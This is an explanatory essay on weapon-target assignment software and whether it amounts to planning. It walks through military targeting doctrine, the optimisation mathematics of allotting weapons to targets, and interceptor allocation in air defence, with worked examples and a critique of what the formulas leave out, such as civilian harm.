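# Weapon-target assignment software and the question of whether it plans

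## What targeting software decides, and what would count as planning

Weapon-target assignment is the problem of allotting a limited set of weapons to a set of targets so that the expected result is best by a stated measure. A headquarters might have ten targets on its list and six missiles ready to fire. A screen shows all ten targets on a map, with a proposed launcher, a flight time and an estimated chance of success beside six of them. The duty officer can accept the proposal, change a line of it or reject it. The other four targets have nothing beside them because of how the software allotted the missiles; nobody in the room decided to leave them alone.

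Air-defence crews, artillery staffs and strike headquarters now use software that ranks or computes pairings of weapons and targets for people to approve. The best-known American example is Maven Smart System. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the system has an algorithm that can propose and rank candidate assets for a given strike, and a user then selects one and orders the strike. The recurring question is whether a tool that only matches weapons to targets is already making a plan with serious consequences, even though a person approves it.

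Suppliers and armed forces usually call these tools decision-support systems, meaning software that gathers information and offers options or recommendations to a person who decides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) found no single clean definition in the literature, so in *Beyond Targeting* they described the AI-enabled kind by six functions. The software takes in many kinds of data, generates information suited to each user's role, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that carry out a decision, shares its knowledge base with other authorized users, and connects directly to existing information and combat systems. One of their examples is a tool that suggests to an artillery officer which units are best able to engage a threat. The term "decision support" means that a person makes the final decision, but it doesn't specify how much the software has already narrowed the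 choice by then.

### The joint targeting cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is the standard public account of how the US military gets from an objective to a strike. Commanders are to follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. Outsiders cannot easily check later wording, because web access to current joint publications requires a military access card, according to the legend of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025) chart. The framework seems not to have changed, because the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still covers the same six phases. The phases can overlap, and staffs repeat them continuously.

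Phase 1 covers the commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent. The joint force commander, who leads an operation involving several services, states the operation's purpose and issues guidance on which targets come first, which ones count as time-sensitive, what actions the force may take against them, and who may approve the target list. The Joint Chiefs want every target tied logically and causally to an objective. Any target value that software later uses to weigh destroying one target against destroying another should therefore trace back to this guidance.

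In phase 2, target development and prioritization, analysts study the enemy as a set of connected systems, such as air defence or fuel supply. They ask how much each part contributes, how soon the enemy would feel its loss, how long restoring it would take and what reserves could make up for it in the meantime. Wrecking a refinery, for example, may change little for weeks if the storage tanks are full. A validation board or similar body checks the candidates against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Component commanders, who lead the air, land, maritime and other parts of the force, then nominate targets, and staff merge the nominations into a draft "joint integrated prioritized target list".

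That draft may hold more targets than the force can engage in the period. Staff then draw a cut line where they expect the resources to run out. The line is only an estimate, so a target above it may go unstruck, and the force may hit one below it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that removing "one seemingly isolated target" can make the entire list ineffective, because the intended effect may depend on hitting several targets together. A formula that only adds up individual target values does not account for this.

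In phase 3, capabilities analysis, staff identify what is vulnerable in each target, match capabilities to those vulnerabilities, rule out infeasible pairings and estimate the effects of the rest, including collateral damage. A pairing might be infeasible even though the weapon would work, because the force has no authority to use it in the country where the target is. The estimates hold only for particular conditions, and they leave out whether the aircraft or missile will survive to reach the target. Weaponeers and planners add that later, using attrition models. A kill probability, the estimated chance that a given weapon destroys a given target, therefore depends on both the chance of arriving and the chance of doing enough damage on arrival, and software that uses only the second will overestimate it.

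Phase 4, "Commander's Decision and Force Assignment", divides decisions among planners and two levels of commander. Component planners assign forces and munitions to specific targets and aimpoints, and arrange timing and supporting aircraft. They need not follow the order of the target list, since operational limits can mean that a lower target is assigned forces before a higher one. The component commander approves the resulting plan. The joint force commander approves, rejects or amends the draft target list, and normally hears a summary of the plan. If planners cannot engage a nominated target, they tell the component commander concerned, who may change the desired effect, look for other means or accept that the objective will not be met in this cycle.

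Under doctrine, commanders are responsible for assigning forces, but their staff propose the pairings of weapons with targets. Software that drafts pairings does work that planners used to do, and the commander still approves the result. How meaningful that approval is depends on what the commander can still see and change, which doctrine cannot specify in advance.

In phase 5, mission planning and force execution, units plan and carry out their missions. This phase also includes dynamic targeting, which handles targets that staff identified too late, or did not select in time, for deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the "target" step, staff validate the target, weaponeer it, draw up options and select one, work that deliberate targeting spreads over three phases. The daily air plan, by contrast, runs on a notional 72-hour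 timeline. In phase 6, combat assessment, staff estimate the damage to the target and anything near it, review how the munitions performed and recommend whether to attack again. They use the results in the next round of targeting.

An appendix on automation classes targeting software as "decision support technology" and encourages commanders to automate steps of the cycle where they can. But the weaponeering programs it describes do more than that label suggests. They use approved weapons data, delivery parameters and accuracies to provide "optimal" pairings of weapon and platform, with the aim of minimizing the forces required. So even in 2018 the doctrine allowed for software that searches for a best answer by a stated measure. The same appendix cautions targeteers against relying on automation for expertise. The Joint Chiefs also rule out letting "a mechanistic or numeric process" alone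 decide whether to authorize a strike that may harm civilians.

### Finding, ranking, weaponeering and allocating

"Targeting" can refer to any of several jobs a program might do. Finding a target means detecting an object, identifying it and fixing its position, such as establishing that a shape in an image is a missile launcher and exactly where it stands. Ranking can mean ordering the targets by importance or ordering the available weapons for one target. Weaponeering means working out what kind and number of weapons a target needs for a desired effect. The answer might be two bombs of a certain type with a certain fuze, and it doesn't depend on how many such bombs the force has left.

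Allocation begins with the shortage. It commits particular weapons to particular targets, and every commitment takes something away from the rest of the list.

Target-by-target ranking, which lists the best weapons for one target at a time, can lead to a poor allocation even when each list is correct. Suppose there are two targets of equal value, a radar and a truck, and two weapons, a missile and a gun. The missile has a 0.8 chance of destroying the radar and a 0.9 chance of destroying the truck. The gun has a 0.7 chance of destroying the truck and cannot reach the radar. The missile therefore ranks first for both targets. An officer who starts with the truck and takes the top suggestion uses the missile there and has nothing left that can reach the radar, so the expected number of targets destroyed is 0.9. Joint assignment, which chooses all the pairs together, matches the missile with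 the radar and the gun with the truck, for an expected 1.5.

The ranking was correct, but it covered only one target, so the officer had to notice what the radar would lose. For any real system, it therefore matters whether the screen shows a ranked list for one target or a complete set of pairings.

A prioritized target list ranks targets but doesn't show how much more one is worth than another. To allocate six missiles, a program needs values that show whether the first target is worth slightly more than the second or as much as the next three together. Somebody has to supply those values or build a rule that produces them, and a commander may approve the ranking without ever seeing them.

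Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also separate weaponeering from allocation in describing the air tasking cycle, though they grant that staffs do the two together in practice. They describe allocation as distributing and sequencing the available assets across all planned missions. They consider it ideal for software and compare it with the routing and scheduling algorithms that FedEx, UPS and Amazon use for deliveries. The comparison is fair, but it makes allocation sound like clerical work, and whether that is right depends on what planning means.

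### Two meanings of planning

In artificial intelligence, planning usually means choosing actions by their predicted results. A textbook planning program starts with a description of the current situation, a set of possible actions and their expected effects, and a goal or measure of success. It then searches for the action, or more often the sequence of actions, whose predicted outcome is best by that standard. Even a simple program that works out how a warehouse robot should fetch three boxes is planning in this sense, without any understanding of the business.

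Military staffs use "planning" in a broader sense. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* defines joint planning as the deliberate process of determining how to implement strategic guidance: how to use military capabilities in time and space to achieve objectives within an acceptable level of risk. This includes arguing about what the guidance implies and how much risk is tolerable, which a program that pairs launchers with targets does not do. Yet the Joint Chiefs also call the product of force assignment a "plan" in *Joint Publication 3-60*, and the air component calls it the master air attack plan. By military usage, then, a finished set of pairings with timings and support is at least a large part of a plan, even if the program that computed it did no joint planning.

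People who argue that allocation software doesn't plan usually call what it does scheduling. Planning means deciding which actions to take, while scheduling means deciding when each of a given set of jobs happens and with which resources. For example, a surgeon who concludes that a patient needs an operation has planned a treatment, and the clerk who then finds a theatre and a time for it has scheduled it.

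The distinction between scheduling and planning works well as long as every job gets done eventually and delay does little harm. But if the clerk has ten urgent patients and six theatre slots, the rota determines who goes without surgery this week. If patients go in strictly by rank until the slots run out, the clerk is only applying the surgeons' priorities. Suppose, though, that the second patient's operation needs two slots and everyone else's needs one. A clerk who may pass over that patient to fit in the sixth and seventh is judging which outcomes are worth more. Scheduling and planning overlap when resources are scarce, so the label on a piece of software is poor evidence of what it does.

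### Four planning tests

It is more useful to ask about particular features. Four of them matter here, and a delivery firm's routing program can illustrate each.

1. The software compares actions by predicted outcome. The routing program estimates the arrival times for several possible routes and proposes the one with the fewest late parcels.
2. It trades targets off against each other. With too few vans, the program leaves one remote parcel for tomorrow so that five others arrive today.
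3. It looks ahead in time. The program keeps a van at the depot in the morning because it expects urgent orders after lunch.
4. In practice it settles what is done. Dispatchers may change the routes, but the vans leave at six and almost nobody does.

The tests are independent. A satellite navigator that picks the quickest road to a single address passes the first but not the second. A printed bus timetable passes the fourth, although it computes nothing.

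They also call for different evidence. The first three require knowing what the software predicts, whether it weighs all the pairings together, and whether it accounts for later rounds. The fourth requires knowing how long the people using the software have to look at a proposal, whether they see the alternatives, and how often they change something. A rule that a human must approve every pairing does not answer the fourth, because approval can mean anything from a fresh analysis to a click. A high acceptance rate does not prove that people have stopped thinking, since the proposals may be good.

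A system could pass all four and still not be an agent with its own goals. The delivery firm chose the program's objective function, the formula the software tries to maximize or minimize. The program does not look for ways to acquire more vans, and it has no stake in being run again. An agent in the stronger sense would carry aims from one situation to the next and find its own ways to advance them. The dispute over "tool AI" and "agent AI" is largely about how clear the distinction between the two is. Planning requires much less than agency in this sense. It takes a set of possible actions, a prediction of what each would bring about, and a measure for choosing among them, which can come entirely from someone else.

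## The mathematical problem: choosing targets for a limited number of weapons

Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to practical decisions, have worked on weapon-target assignment since the 1950s. Kline (2017), in *Real-Time Heuristic Algorithms for the Static Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, traces the published work to a 1957 talk by Merrill Flood and to *A Target-Assignment Problem*, which Alan Manne based on the talk a year later. Manne related the problem to "personnel assignment", in which an employer matches people to jobs. The military version is harder because several weapons can be assigned to the same target, and each adds less than the one before it, since the target may already be destroyed.

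Manne's problem is one of static assignment. It allots every weapon at once, and nobody sees the result of one shot before choosing the next. For individual weapons, the problem is:

$$\text{minimize} \quad \sum_{j} V_j \prod_{i} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j} x_{ij} \le 1 \ \text{ for every weapon } i, \qquad x_{ij} = 0 \text{ or } 1$$

Here $i$ numbers the weapons and $j$ the targets. $V_j$ is the value of target $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the kill probability of weapon $i$ against target $j$. The decision variable $x_{ij}$ is 1 if weapon $i$ goes to target $j$ and 0 otherwise. The second line limits each weapon to at most one target.

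In the formula, $1-p_{ij}$ is the chance that target $j$ survives weapon $i$. If the weapon is assigned to another target, the exponent is 0, so the term becomes 1 and has no effect on the product. The symbol $\prod$ multiplies the terms for all the weapons, which gives the chance that the target survives everything fired at it. Multiplying by $V_j$ gives the target's expected surviving value, and $\sum$ adds this up over all the targets. For example, if two missiles with kill probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 are fired at a target worth 10, the target survives with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and contributes 1.5 to the total.

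Minimizing the surviving value is the same as maximizing the value destroyed, because the two add up to a fixed total. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2003) uses a version that groups weapons by type, in which $x_{ij}$ can be any whole number up to the stock of type $i$. Both versions take the target values and kill probabilities as given and include no way to check them.

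### Three identical weapons and three targets

Suppose three identical weapons face three targets. Target A has a value of 10 and each weapon has a 0.5 chance of destroying it. For B the value is 6 and the chance 0.6, and for C they are 3 and 0.8. The gain from a shot is the amount it takes off the expected surviving value:

| Target | Value | Kill probability | Gain from first shot | Gain from second shot | Gain from third shot |
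|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| B | 6 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| C | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

The second shot at A gains only 2.5 because half the time the first shot has already destroyed it. With three weapons, the best choice is the three largest gains in the table, which are 5, 3.6 and 2.5. A gets two shots, B gets one and C gets none, and the expected surviving value falls from 19 to 7.9.

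Always taking the shot with the largest remaining gain is called the maximum marginal return rule. It goes back to *On Optimum Target Assignments*, a 1959 note by denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling. As Ahuja and colleagues point out, the rule gives the best answer when all the weapons are identical. Any weapon can then make any of the shots, and each further shot at a target gains less than the one before, so no other choice of three shots can gain more in total.

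If C's value rises from 3 to 3.2, the first shot at C gains 2.56, slightly more than the second shot at A, so the third weapon moves from A to C. The switch happens at a value of 3.125, about 4% above C's original value. The order of importance is still A, B, C, so a commander who had approved only the ranking would see no difference.

Less obviously, a higher kill probability against one target can shift a weapon to another. If each weapon's chance of destroying A rose to 0.7, the first shot there would gain 7 and the second only 2.1. The third weapon would then go to C, whose value is still 3.

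Multiplying the survival chances also assumes that shots miss independently of each other. Suppose the missiles always hit the coordinates they are given, but the coordinates for A are wrong half the time. Each missile still has a 0.5 chance of destroying A, but a second missile sent to the same coordinates adds nothing, because it fails whenever the first one does. Under the formula, the second missile would still appear to add 2.5, so it would be assigned to A instead of C, where it would have added 2.4.

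A program that solves this problem passes the first two planning tests. It compares assignments by their predicted outcomes, and it assigns no weapon to C because the weapon would achieve more against A. It fails the third test, looking ahead in time, because a static problem has only one round of firing. The fourth test is whether people act on the result without changing it, which can't be determined from the mathematics.

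### Why the best pair first can be a mistake

The maximum marginal return rule is no longer reliable when the weapons differ. Take two targets, each with a value of 1, and two weapons. Weapon 1 has a 0.9 chance of destroying target 1 and a 0.8 chance of destroying target 2. Weapon 2 has a 0.8 chance against target 1 but only 0.1 against target 2. If both weapons fire, there are four possible assignments:

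| Weapon 1 goes to | Weapon 2 goes to | Expected value destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | Target 2 | 1.0 |
| Target 2 | Target 1 | 1.6 |
| Target 1 | Target 1 | 0.98 |
| Target 2 | Target 2 | 0.82 |

The rule first assigns weapon 1 to target 1, the best single pair, at 0.9. The most weapon 2 can then add is 0.1, against target 2, for a total of 1.0. Joint assignment gives 1.6 by sending weapon 1 to target 2 and weapon 2 to target 1. Compared with the rule's choice, this loses only 0.1 at target 1, because weapon 2 is nearly as good there, and gains 0.7 at target 2.

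In the earlier example of the radar and the truck, the officer went wrong by looking at one target's list at a time. The rule here covers every weapon and every target at each step, but its result still falls more than a third short of what was available. It compares the gains from the next shot but leaves out what each weapon could have done elsewhere.

Air defence researchers call joint assignment "multi-threat". In *A Survey on Weapon Target Allocation Models and Applications*, Asadi Ghanbari, Mohammadnia and colleagues contrast it with a "threat-by-threat" approach, which they associate with greedy algorithms. These algorithms make the choice that looks best at each step and never revise it.

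### What NP-completeness implies

With two weapons and two targets, anyone can list all the assignments. With $m$ weapons and $n$ targets, there are $n^m$ assignments if every weapon must fire, and more if some can be held back. Twenty weapons and twenty targets give about $10^{26}$, and a computer checking a billion a second would need more than three billion years to check them all.

Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete. The term applies to problems with a yes-or-no answer, so it refers to a slightly different version of the problem, which is to decide whether any assignment leaves an expected surviving value of at most a given number $k$ (nearly42, *Weapon-target assignment problem*, blog post, 2013).

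NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution when the answer is yes. "Quickly" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For weapon-target assignment, the computer calculates the surviving value under the proposed assignment and compares it with $k$. "Complete" means a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into this one. A quick method for every case of weapon-target assignment would therefore give a quick method for every problem in NP, including many scheduling and routing problems for which researchers have sought one for decades. Finding the best assignment is at least as hard as answering the yes-or-no version, so it is called NP-hard.

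A case with two equally valuable targets, and weapons that each work equally well against either, shows why the problem is hard. A target's chance of surviving is the product of its chances of surviving each weapon assigned to it. The surviving value is lowest when the weapons are divided so that these products are as nearly equal as possible for the two targets. No known fast method always finds the most even split. nearly42 proves the hardness result from the closely related problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list multiply to exactly a given number.

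The problem is hard because a single weapon cannot be divided between targets. If weapons were divisible, like fuel, the difficulty would disappear. Kline proves that the formula is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, so a program that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point. Carrasco Vidal (2025), in *Computational Efficiency vs. Optimality in Weapon-Target Assignment*, calls the formula non-convex, but Kline is right, since each target's term is an exponential of a linear expression in the $x_{ij}$.

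Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that the problem is NP-complete, which rules out a polynomial-time method only if P differs from NP, as most experts believe but nobody has proved. Their result is often overstated. Kline takes it as proof that no method can find the best assignment in polynomial time, and Asadi Ghanbari and colleagues conclude that the computing time of any optimal algorithm grows exponentially. Even if P differs from NP, the result concerns how the hardest cases behave as problems grow. It does not determine how long a particular problem with 50 interceptors will take, and some special cases, such as those with identical weapons, are easy.

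The result influenced practice early on. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), a Bell Labs paper on defending the United States and its allies against ballistic missiles, gives NP-completeness as the reason for using heuristics, methods that usually find a good answer but do not guarantee the best one.

### Exact methods and heuristics

Branch and bound is a standard way to find the best assignment and prove that it is the best. The program splits the possible assignments into groups, such as those that send weapon 1 to target 1 and those that don't. For each group it computes a bound, a value that no assignment in the group can beat. If the bound is no better than the value of an assignment already found, the program discards the whole group without checking each assignment in it.

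Suppose the program has already found the assignment worth 1.6 in the two-weapon example and is now checking the group of assignments that send weapon 1 to target 1. A crude bound adds weapon 2's highest kill probability, 0.8, to the 0.9 from weapon 1. The total, 1.7, is more than 1.6, so the program has to search the group. A tighter bound takes into account that weapon 1 has probably already destroyed target 1, so weapon 2 can add at most 0.1. This lowers the bound to 1.0, and the program can discard the group. Tighter bounds take longer to compute but reduce the amount of searching.

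According to Ahuja and colleagues, no exact method could solve even a general problem of 20 weapons and 20 targets before their work, a working paper that a journal published in 2007. They built several branch-and-bound programs and a separate heuristic. The heuristic starts from a good assignment and looks for profitable exchanges, in which one weapon takes over another's target, that weapon takes over a third's, and so on, across as many as eight targets. A single swap of this kind turns the 1.0 in the two-weapon example into 1.6. These are the times they reported on a desktop computer, using their most consistent exact method:

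| Weapons | Targets | Exact method | Heuristic | Heuristic's reported gap from the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.6 seconds | under 0.001 seconds | 0% |
| 40 | 40 | 51 seconds | 0.015 seconds | 0% |
| 80 | 80 | 58,477 seconds (about 16 hours) | 0.156 seconds | 0.0003% |
| 200 | 200 | no result | 1.1 seconds | 0.0008% |

The paper's summary describes solving problems with up to 80 weapons and 80 targets optimally, and up to 200 of each almost optimally, "within a few seconds". That time applies only to the heuristic. The speed of the exact methods depends on the ratio of weapons to targets as well as the size of the problem. One of them took 0.06 seconds for 80 weapons and 160 targets, but could not finish with 40 weapons and 10 targets. When targets are plentiful, few of them need a second weapon, and the problem becomes much more like matching people to jobs.

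Ahuja and colleagues concluded that the problem was now "well-solved", but they had tested their methods on random numbers because the real data are classified. Every kill probability lay between 0.60 and 0.90, so every weapon was fairly good against every target. The tests therefore could not include a weapon with a 0.1 chance against one target and 0.8 against another, which made the greedy rule above fail. The tiny gaps also measure only how far an assignment is from the formula's best answer. If the true kill probability is 0.6 where the staff entered 0.7, an assignment within 0.0008% of the optimum may still be poor.

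Another approach approximates the curved formula with straight lines. Taking logarithms turns the product for each target into a sum, which leaves one smooth curve per target that short straight segments can follow closely. Manne showed in 1958 that a linear approximation would usually come close to the original problem. Andersen, Pavlikov and Toffolo (2022) describe such approximations as relatively easy to solve even for large problems. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, places straight-line approximations both above and below the curve so the user can control the error.

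Exact methods have since become much faster. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, report handling problems with 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop, and finding exact solutions in seconds to problems that used to take hours. Branch-price-and-cut works with packages of weapons, such as "weapons 3 and 8 together on target 5". The program can compute in advance how much of the target's value would survive each package, so choosing among packages only involves adding these values. There are far too many packages to list, so the program starts with a few and generates others that could improve the answer. It also adds constraints called cuts, which rule out fractional mixtures of packages, and branches if the solution is still not in whole numbers. For the static problem, computing time is now a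 weak reason to use a greedy rule, at least when the software has seconds to work with.

A direct comparison published the same year in a Chilean naval journal reached the opposite conclusion. Carrasco Vidal simulated six ships defending themselves against 12 anti-ship missiles. The exact method took 0.1202 seconds and left a surviving threat value of 12.65, while a greedy rule took 0.0008 seconds and left 13.88. He describes the exact method as 9.7% better and 137 times slower, and judges the greedy rule more practical because a delay of over 100 milliseconds might be unacceptable in combat.

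The numbers give that conclusion only limited support, because they come from a single scenario and the "exact" method solved a straight-line approximation of the problem. The length of the delay, compared with the time the defenders have, matters more than the ratio of 137. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 36 metres in 0.12 seconds, a delay that hardly matters if an officer then has to read and approve the result. It could matter if the software recalculates many times a second without waiting for anyone, or if the problem is much larger. The 9.7%, meanwhile, is a difference in how much of the threat gets through.

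*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no central computer. Each unit knows only its own weapons and the targets it can see, bids for targets according to the gain it could add, and exchanges messages with its neighbours until they agree. Bids for different targets can be accepted at the same time, because a target's chance of surviving depends only on the weapons sent to it. In simulations, the method found better assignments with less communication than the older methods tested. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses graphics processors to improve many candidate solutions at once. It tests this method on weapon-target assignment, among other problems, and reports that the method's advantage is largest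 under a strict time limit.

*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), a paper on assignment driven by large language models, separates choosing targets from guiding the interceptors, because solving both together is too slow. It scores each pair of interceptor and target and minimizes the total score, with every interceptor going to exactly one target. If nothing else links the interceptors, each gets the target with which it has the lowest score. This is fast, but it ignores the trade-offs between targets that make the assignment a joint decision.

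### What the formula leaves out

Mammadov and colleagues write in their introduction that advanced assignment algorithms "minimize collateral damage and help prevent the inadvertent escalation of conflicts". The formula they minimize has two parts, the surviving value of the targets and the cost of the weapons. It does not account for danger to civilians or the enemy's response, though better assignments might reduce collateral damage indirectly, for example by stopping more incoming missiles.

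Manne's static formula has no penalty for firing. More shots can only lower the surviving value, so there is never a reason to hold back a weapon that has some chance of destroying something. A strike that would kill a family next to the target gets the same score as one in an empty field if the target value and kill probability are the same. Some researchers have added a term for collateral damage. *Effect-based weapon-target assignment with minimised collateral damage* is among the works that cite *The weapon-target assignment problem*, a survey of the field by Kline, Ahner and Hill (2019). The formula also leaves out legal duties on the choice of weapon and target unless someone adds them.

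Escalation is harder to add to a sum over single targets, because it may depend on which targets are struck together. Striking one radar might look like a local attack, but striking five on the same night might look like the start of a larger war.

The formula also assumes that staff have identified each target correctly. Asadi Ghanbari and colleagues list identification among the uncertainties of the problem, and Carrasco Vidal describes judging a target's intent as subjective and dependent on the operator's experience. These doubts are reduced to a single number before the assignment begins. Suppose an object has a 0.8 chance of being a missile launcher worth 10 and a 0.2 chance of being a bus. Staff could reduce the object's value to 8, but that treats hitting a bus as only a wasted shot. If they count hitting the bus as a loss of 40, the expected value of destroying the object is 0.8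 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, so they have no reason to fire.

Even without these additions, someone has to choose what the formula measures. Asadi Ghanbari and colleagues distinguish defending by destroying the most valuable incoming targets from defending by saving the most valuable assets. Suppose two missiles are heading for each of two towns, one missile is enough to destroy a town, and the defenders have two interceptors, each with a 0.9 chance of destroying the missile it is fired at. If all four missiles have the same value, firing at one missile from each pair scores the same as firing at both missiles from one pair, 1.8 expected kills. But the first choice loses both towns for certain, while the second abandons one town and saves the other with probability 0.81. The second choice therefore scores higher under a formula based on assets, and Asadi Ghanbari and colleagues call this a preferential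 defence.

Norkin also considers maximizing the chance of destroying every target, which suits cases where missing one would defeat the purpose of the strike. With the three identical weapons from the earlier example, targets A, B and C would each get one, because leaving any target alone makes the chance of destroying all three zero. The target values no longer affect the assignment.

### Hard limits and penalties

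A factor such as civilian harm can enter the problem as a constraint or a penalty. A constraint is a hard limit that rules out any assignment exceeding it, whatever the assignment would achieve. A penalty worsens an assignment's score in the objective function, so enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

Suppose that C, worth 3.2 in the example with three identical weapons, stands beside a house, and staff estimate that a shot at it would kill 0.2 civilians on average. A penalty of 1 point per expected death lowers the gain from attacking C from 2.56 to 2.36, so the third weapon goes back to A. But if someone raises C's value to 4, the gain after the penalty is 3.0 and the weapon goes to C. The penalty is an exchange rate between civilian lives and target value, so changing the target values also changes how much expected civilian harm the program allows.

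With a hard limit of 0.1 expected deaths per target, the program would never attack C, however valuable it was. A limit of 0.3 would allow the attack, and the 0.2 expected deaths would then have no effect on the choice. The program would treat C like a target in an empty field and would not favor a less harmful alternative that was almost as good. A designer can combine the two methods, using a limit to rule out the worst outcomes and a penalty for harm below it. Both rely on the estimate of 0.2, so neither protects the people in the house if there are more of them than the staff believe.

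Norkin shows that a model can either include the cost of the weapons in the objective function or cap total spending. If the objective in the example subtracted 3 points for each shot, the first shots at A and B, worth 5 and 3.6, would still be worthwhile, but the third weapon would stay unused. A spending cap high enough for all three weapons would make no difference.

Limits can also include a minimum result, as in Norkin, where the user can set a minimum probability of destroying a particular target. If A must be destroyed with a probability of at least 0.85, all three weapons must be assigned to it, because two give a probability of only 0.75 and three give 0.875. That leaves no weapons for B and C, and the expected value destroyed falls from 11.1 to 8.75. If the required probability is 0.9, no assignment of three weapons can meet it.

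Someone has to decide in advance what the program does when it finds no assignment that meets every constraint. It can report that there is no solution, or it can offer the assignment that comes closest. Huang and colleagues add up the amounts by which each candidate breaks its constraints and prefer the one with the smallest total. Any candidate that respects every limit therefore beats any that doesn't, but if the search has found none when time runs out, the best candidate still breaks at least one limit. A limit on civilian harm is then guaranteed only if the program checks the final assignment and rejects it for breaking that limit, and an officer who sees only the proposed pairings cannot tell whether the program made that check.

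## Air defence: assigning interceptors when more missiles may follow

Air-defence crews rarely face the static problem, in which every target is in view from the start and nobody sees a result before the last shot. Missiles arrive over minutes or hours, some interceptors miss, and the attacker may have more missiles to send. The crew and its software therefore work in a loop. Radars track each object, and the software ranks the objects by the danger they pose, a step called threat evaluation. The crew or the software then assigns weapons to the objects and fires. After seeing the results, they repeat the ranking and assignment with the missiles and interceptors that are left.

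According to Laird's 2016 master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Heterogeneous Defensive Naval Weapon Assignment to Swarming Threats in Real-Time*, systems on American warships at the time generally prioritised the threat with the least time until impact and recommended a weapon against it. The weapon systems did not communicate with each other, so each recommendation took little account of the defence as a whole.

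A loop that makes the best choice for each round can still waste interceptors, because an interceptor fired now is not available later. Dynamic assignment decides in stages and may hold interceptors back. To do that, the software needs an estimate of what missiles may follow.

### A second missile that may not come

Suppose a battery has two interceptors left, each with a 0.7 chance of stopping a missile. One missile is heading for a power station worth 10. A second missile, aimed at a port also worth 10, will follow with probability $q$. The battery has time for only one round of firing at each missile.

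The first interceptor saves an expected 7 points of value at the power station. Firing the second interceptor at the same time helps only if the first misses, so it adds an expected 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 points. Holding it for the port adds 7 points if the second missile comes, which has probability $q$, so it adds $7q$ on average. Holding it is therefore better when $q$ is more than 0.3.

The battery's defence of the power station depends on the forecast. The station survives with probability 0.91 if the battery fires two interceptors and 0.7 if it fires one. If an intelligence officer raises $q$ from 0.29 to 0.31, the battery switches from two interceptors to one, and the chance of losing the station rises from 9% to 30%, although nothing about the missile heading for it has changed. The expected benefit of the switch at that point is only 0.07.

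In general, if the first asset is worth $V_1$, the second $V_2$, and each interceptor has kill probability $p$, holding is better when

$$q > (1-p)\,\frac{V_1}{V_2}$$

If the port were worth 30, the battery should hold an interceptor for it at any forecast above 0.1. The threshold also falls as the interceptors get better, because a second shot is then less likely to be needed. A staff that overestimates its interceptors will therefore hold one too readily. If it believes $p$ is 0.9, it will hold at a forecast of 0.2, but if $p$ is actually 0.5, it should hold only when the forecast is above 0.5.

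The example also ends after the second missile, so a leftover interceptor has no value, although in a longer war it could defend something the next day. If the designer gives a leftover interceptor a value above 2.1, the program holds back the second one even when $q$ is zero. The designer's choice of that value therefore affects the power station's protection, as the forecast does.

In *Optimal Multi-stage Allocation of Weapons to Targets*, Ahner and Parson treat a larger problem of the same kind, in which the first targets are known and the second group follows a random distribution. Their program simulates possible second groups, estimates what weapons would be worth against them, and uses those estimates in the first assignment. They prove that the method finds the best answer for two stages, given the distribution. Such a program passes the third planning test, which is whether it looks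 ahead in time.

### Looking before the second shot

The battery can do better if it has time to fire one interceptor at the first missile, see the result, and fire again before impact. If the first shot misses, a second shot at the same missile adds 7, which is at least as much as holding it would. If the first shot hits, the battery keeps the second interceptor for the port. The expected value saved under each policy is:

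| Policy | Formula | $q$ = 0.2 | $q$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire both at once | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Fire one and hold the other | 7 + 7$q$ | 8.4 | 10.5 |
| Fire one, look, then decide | 9.1 + 4.9$q$ | 10.1 | 11.6 |

The battery no longer needs a forecast to choose when the assets are of equal value, but it still does if the port is worth more. With the port at 30 and $q$ at 0.5, the second interceptor adds 7 if fired at a missile that has just survived the first shot and 10.5 if kept. By this measure, the best policy is to keep the interceptor for a missile that may never come rather than fire it at the one already in view.

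Firing, observing and firing again is known as shoot-look-shoot. Hosein and Athans, in *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, a 1989 paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed it for the defence of several assets. Their two examples of where it would apply were a naval group with Aegis ships and the American missile-defence programme of the time. In their two-stage version, the defender chooses how many of $M$ interceptors to fire first, $m_1$, and how to divide them among the assets, $X$:

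$$\max_{m_1,\,X} \; E\left[\,J\left(n_2,\; M-m_1\right)\right]$$

Here $n_2$ is the number of missiles still heading for each asset after the first stage, which depends on chance. $J$ is the most value the defender can expect to save from that position with the remaining interceptors. $E$ averages over the possible outcomes of the first stage. The second stage is an ordinary static problem because no stage follows it. The first stage is the difficult one because each choice changes the odds of every position that could follow.

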